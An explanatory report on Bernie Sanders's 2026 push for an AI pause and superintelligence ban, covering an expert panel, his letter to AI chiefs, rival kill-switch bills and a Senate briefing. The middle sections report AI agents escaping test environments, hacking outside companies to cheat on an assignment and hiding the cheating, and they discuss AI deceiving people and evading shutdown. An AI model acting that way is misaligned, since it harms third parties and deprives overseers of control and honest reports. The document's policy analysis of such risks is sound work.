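Five weeks after announcing the moratorium, Sanders held a public panel at the Capitol on whether AI could wipe out humanity. By the end of September 2026, he had also written to three AI chief executives to demand a pause, proposed a ban on superintelligence, and brought Hinton to Washington to brief senators in private. These efforts were mainly about the danger that people will lose control of AI, though he continued to talk about jobs.

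### The April panel and the 10 to 20% estimate

The panel met on the evening of 29 April, which was the morning of 30 April for the two speakers in China. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark and David Krueger spoke in person. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of powerful technologies. Krueger researches AI at the University of Montreal. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined by video.

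Sanders opened with a list of harms, starting with job losses. He said very credible sources thought the United States could lose tens of millions of jobs within ten years. But in the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he asked the two Chinese speakers nothing about work. He mostly asked how AI could escape human control and how countries might cooperate to prevent it.

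Hinton wasn't at the briefing, but Sanders asked the four speakers whether people like him were exaggerating when they gave AI a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. All four said such warnings weren't overstated, and Tegmark thought the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI was probably much higher than 20%.

Their agreement is weak support for the estimate, because Sanders chose the speakers and Zeng said that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed the same statement against superintelligence. Zeng's reasons also differed from Hinton's. He worried that people would trust systems that process information without understanding it, which he said could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence. Hinton thinks language models do understand, and fears them because they may soon understand more than we do.

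Hinton gave the 10 to 20% estimate to BBC radio in December 2024 as the chance of extinction within 30 years, a time limit that Sanders left out. In June 2025 he said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that the estimate was a gut feeling. He had also explained in 2024 that his own view of the risk was above 50%, and that he gave a lower figure out of respect for experts who think the danger is small.

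The result of such an allowance depends heavily on how he makes it. Suppose he believes the risk is 50% and a colleague he respects says 1%. The plain average is about 25%. Forecasters often average the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 99 combine to about 1 to 10, or 9%. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by more than the width of Hinton's range.

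Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the risk is tiny. But Hinton isn't an outlier among researchers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers led by Katja Grace, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

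Nobody knows how large the risk is, but many people who build these systems think it is too high to ignore. That is enough to justify compulsory safety tests, which would do little harm if the fear turns out to be wrong. The case for a permanent ban is less clear, because a ban would give up whatever a safe superintelligence could do for medicine or science.

Most of the public criticism was about the guest list. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's "AI cooperation fantasy" dangerous, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation set the global standard.

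### The incidents in the August letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This gave Sanders more concrete evidence than an estimate. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that their companies were losing control of the technology, but his letter doesn't mention jobs.

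His account of the OpenAI incident holds up fairly well. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to two models, while Sanders's office later wrote of more than 1,000 agents. Both can be right, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Axios reported that the agents broke in to find answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders called the hack a clear violation of federal law, but that is less certain. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and a court would have to decide whether anyone at OpenAI had intended this.

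Sanders added that models at Anthropic and Meta had "similarly escaped their control". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives a somewhat different account of the Anthropic case. Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so they attacked real systems without having broken out of anything. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. CNN reported in August that Meta had also confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. Sanders made the cases sound more alike than they were, but a model that ignores signs of a real victim is dangerous even if human error gave it the opportunity.

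The letter's weakest claim is about biology. Sanders wrote that AI had just created new viruses "for the first time ever", without naming the research. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute had already announced viruses designed with AI in September 2025. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and skilled biologists had to make and test them. Sanders was careful to write that such work "could" lead to weapons that kill tens of millions, but he did not explain how much more that would take.

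He also mentioned a recent call for a pause button from "the top scientists" at the three companies. He probably meant the July open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, which 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* describes. The signatories can't all have been top scientists, but it is remarkable in any industry for so many employees to worry publicly about their employers' main product.

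### The demand for a pause

Sanders asked the three men to "stand by your words". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta had promised to stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI had promised to halt at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

Each promise had a condition, and each company decided for itself when the condition was met. In OpenAI's policy, "critical" is a defined level that the company tests for. Sanders used the word in its everyday sense when he wrote that AI "capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold". To support this, he quoted the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to nuclear weapons. Sanders has a good case that companies shouldn't judge their own products, but that objection is to how they wrote their promises and doesn't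 show that they broke them.

Sanders ended by threatening that if the companies didn't act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will". He couldn't carry out that threat from the minority, and the companies did not pause. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced his bill.

### What the ban bill would do

Sanders wrote the bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses two names for the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. Sanders and Casar unveiled the legislation on 23 September.

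*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the United States government. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system.

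The pause would be temporary and would apply to less powerful systems. Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its safety rules. After that, a company would have to send the department its plans before building an advanced model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor the model during development and could require the company to remove dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command. The company would need final approval to release the model publicly. If the model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction.

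Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, sums up the sponsors' approach with the quotation "You hit the brakes". Anyone who tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

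The pause could last for years. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the agency took a year to open, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014. A president who opposed the pause would have a reason to set up the department faster, since that would be the only way to end the pause without a new law, but could also appoint people who would approve everything.

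Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

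The bill's summary lists no provisions on jobs, wages or ownership, although preventing displacement is one of the conditions for lifting Sanders's data center moratorium. Yet if Hinton is right, the ban might do more to prevent mass unemployment than a shorter work week or a robot tax. The first part of the bill's definition of superintelligence roughly describes the kind of AI that he thinks would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move into. If nobody could build it, a call-center agent who lost her job would still find work that people do better than machines. The ban wouldn't save her call-center job, because software can answer a bank's phones without being superintelligent.

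### Whether regulators could enforce the definition

The first problem with the definition is the word "match". If the summary is accurate, the bill would cover systems that only equal human abilities. Roll Call and Cappelletti both describe it as covering systems that exceed them, which is the usual meaning of superintelligence. The bill also needs to specify which humans it means, because the best models of 2026 already answer questions about medicine, law and programming better than most adults, but not always better than a specialist. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can do most things as well as a person. By that description, the ban may cover Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders announced the bill.

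Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, so he can't have meant to outlaw everything on the market. The department would have to read the definition narrowly, perhaps by setting tests. If it tested a model on 100 kinds of professional work and the model matched a typical professional in 70, officials would have to decide whether 70 was a "broad range". If another week of training would raise the total to 85, they would also have to decide whether that training was an easy modification.

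Nobody can safely test the second part of the definition directly, because that would mean letting an AI try to overthrow a government. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. The weapons criterion is fairly practical to test, because researchers can compare how well people do on harmless stand-in tasks with and without a model's help. The deception criterion is much too broad, because it would cover poker programs, which were bluffing professional players years before ChatGPT came out and are no threat to humanity.

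Prosecution would also be difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company could build a banned system without meaning to. A jury might hesitate to send an engineer to prison for 20 years because her model turned out more capable than she expected. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against a company that trained a model without approval, since they would only have to prove that it hadn't applied for it.

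The bill would therefore depend mainly on the approval rule, which would work only if officials could tell which models needed approval. The obvious method is to count the operations used in training, as Sanders's June bill on public ownership does, with a threshold of 10^25. Training on that scale needs a large data center, which is hard to hide. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would gradually cover smaller companies and universities.

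None of this would bind developers in other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and replied that no other industry sets its own rules according to how much risk it likes. That is a reason to prefer compulsory rules to voluntary ones, but it doesn't answer the objection. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan didn't disarm first, and the two sides agreed on inspections. His example supports the bill's instruction to seek international agreements better than it supports a pause that starts at home.

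Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. They agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). This fell far short of a ban, though it was more cooperation than Sanders's critics in April had wanted.

### The rival bills

Other members of Congress were drafting weaker measures at the same time. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing it with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. The text wasn't public, but Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International,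 2026) describes what is probably the same bill. In its account, developers would have a "duty of care" to avoid catastrophic risks, and federal authorities could ask a court to stop a dangerous model.

Two other bills would require a kill switch, a way of shutting a model down in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one in the House in July. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the other on 15 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it and asked whether every search engine would need a switch too.

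| Bill | Main sponsors | What a company could do with a new advanced model | When the government could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders and Casar | Nothing until the rules exist, then build and release it with approval | Before development starts |
| Duty of care | Probably Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Build and release it while avoiding catastrophic risks | When it can persuade a court that the model is dangerous |
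| House kill switch | Lieu and Moran | Build and release it with a means of shutting it down | When the model could cause catastrophic harm |
| Senate kill switch | Kennedy | Build and release it with a means of shutting it down | When the model looks dangerous |

The bills differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Sanders's bill would require a company to satisfy the government before going ahead, as a drug company does, while a duty of care would let the company go ahead and leave the government to find and prove the danger. A duty of care would be poorly suited to an incident like the one at OpenAI, because the company took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents had done. But it could work without a new department, and it wouldn't stop useful research while officials wrote rules.

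The companies' preferences fit this difference. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its support doesn't prove the bill was too weak, since a company worried about catastrophe might also want a law. But The Next Web noted that OpenAI was asking for rules built around things it said it already did, and such rules would have required little change from it.

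### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference hosted by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now a right-wing podcast host, spoke there too. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that they agreed unchecked AI was dangerous and Washington was moving too slowly. Sanders wanted his proposed pause and ban. In CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*, he went further than he had in the spring, when he compared AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics as problems that countries had to solve together.

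Bannon had already backed a ban in October 2025, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Hinton also signed. He also shares some of Sanders's fears about work. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI would destroy the entry-level office jobs that people rely on in their twenties.

The alliance between Bannon and Sanders is narrow. Bannon is a nationalist who has spent years urging the United States to cut its economic ties with China, while Sanders invites Chinese scientists to the Capitol and wants a treaty. They can both support a ban without agreeing on who should own the companies or what displaced workers should get. Their alliance suits a bill about control better than one about profit sharing, which may be one reason Sanders left jobs out of the ban.

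Bannon also has no vote in Congress, and the Republicans who do were divided. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on the day of the conference that Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Hawley had worked with Mark Warner the previous autumn on a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI, so at least one populist Republican was willing to legislate on jobs as well. But Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A week later he told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

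### The private briefing of 16 September

Sanders had complained at the April panel that the Senate had held no serious discussion of extinction. On 9 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders was inviting senators from both parties to a one-hour briefing on the 16th. The listed speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. In his letter to colleagues, Sanders promised a discussion of the hack and of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". As with his August letter to the companies, the passages Curi quotes don't mention jobs.

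Cappelletti confirmed on 23 September that Sanders had "hosted colleagues for a briefing with experts" the week before. Hinton spoke to journalists after addressing the senators, and HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) also places him at the closed meeting on the 16th. Tegmark gave an interview soon afterward about the new mood in Washington. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) quotes him as wanting an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs. Cotra was on the program, but press reports from after the event don't seem to mention her. There also doesn't seem to be a public list of the senators who came, so it is hard to say how bipartisan the audience was.

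Most of what the speakers told the senators is also unknown. According to an automatically generated summary on HuffPost Greece's page, Hinton warned about AI systems that improve themselves and proposed that the law require shutdown mechanisms, and Rand Paul objected. Paul's known objection was to Kennedy's bill on the Senate floor the day before, so the summary may have combined two events.

No company was due to speak. The Next Web contrasted this with the Senate's AI forums of 2023, where executives told senators which rules they could accept. Without the companies, senators avoided a sales pitch, but nobody from OpenAI was there to answer questions about the hack. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that senators of both parties had been sending the company such questions separately. With three speakers and one hour, senators can't have learned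 much more than what worried the speakers most.

Hinton knows more about this subject than about employment. But his estimate of the risk of extinction is still a guess, and the senators could learn more from Cotra, who had examined what the agents did.

### What Hinton has said about a pause or a ban

Hinton once doubted that anyone could stop AI. In May 2023 he told CNN that he hadn't signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought the Chinese wouldn't stop even if Americans did. Warner and others now raise the same objection to Sanders's proposals.

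Hinton had changed his position by October 2025, when he signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the call five months later in the findings of the moratorium bill. The signatories wanted the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar's ban has no such condition and would remain in force until Congress repealed it, even if researchers solved the problem of control. Their bill also goes further than the call by pausing advanced AI, while the call covered only superintelligence. None of Hinton's reported remarks endorses the bill, and he briefed the senators a week before its sponsors unveiled it.

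That week he also told CNN that a kill switch wouldn't work in the long run, The News International reported. This fits his argument at Georgetown that a sufficiently persuasive AI would talk people out of using one. A switch can still be worth having for the few years before AI can defeat it, so his view needn't contradict the proposal in HuffPost Greece's summary. In October he joined the 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI. Such a body would partly meet his 2023 objection, since its rules could apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones.

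Hinton told journalists after the briefing that Congress had "maybe a year" to set limits, which would end in mid-September 2027 if counted from 16 September 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill had no number when they unveiled it, and by early December it seems to have had no hearing or vote. None of the rival bills appears to have become law either. All of these bills will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, more than eight months before Hinton's year would end.
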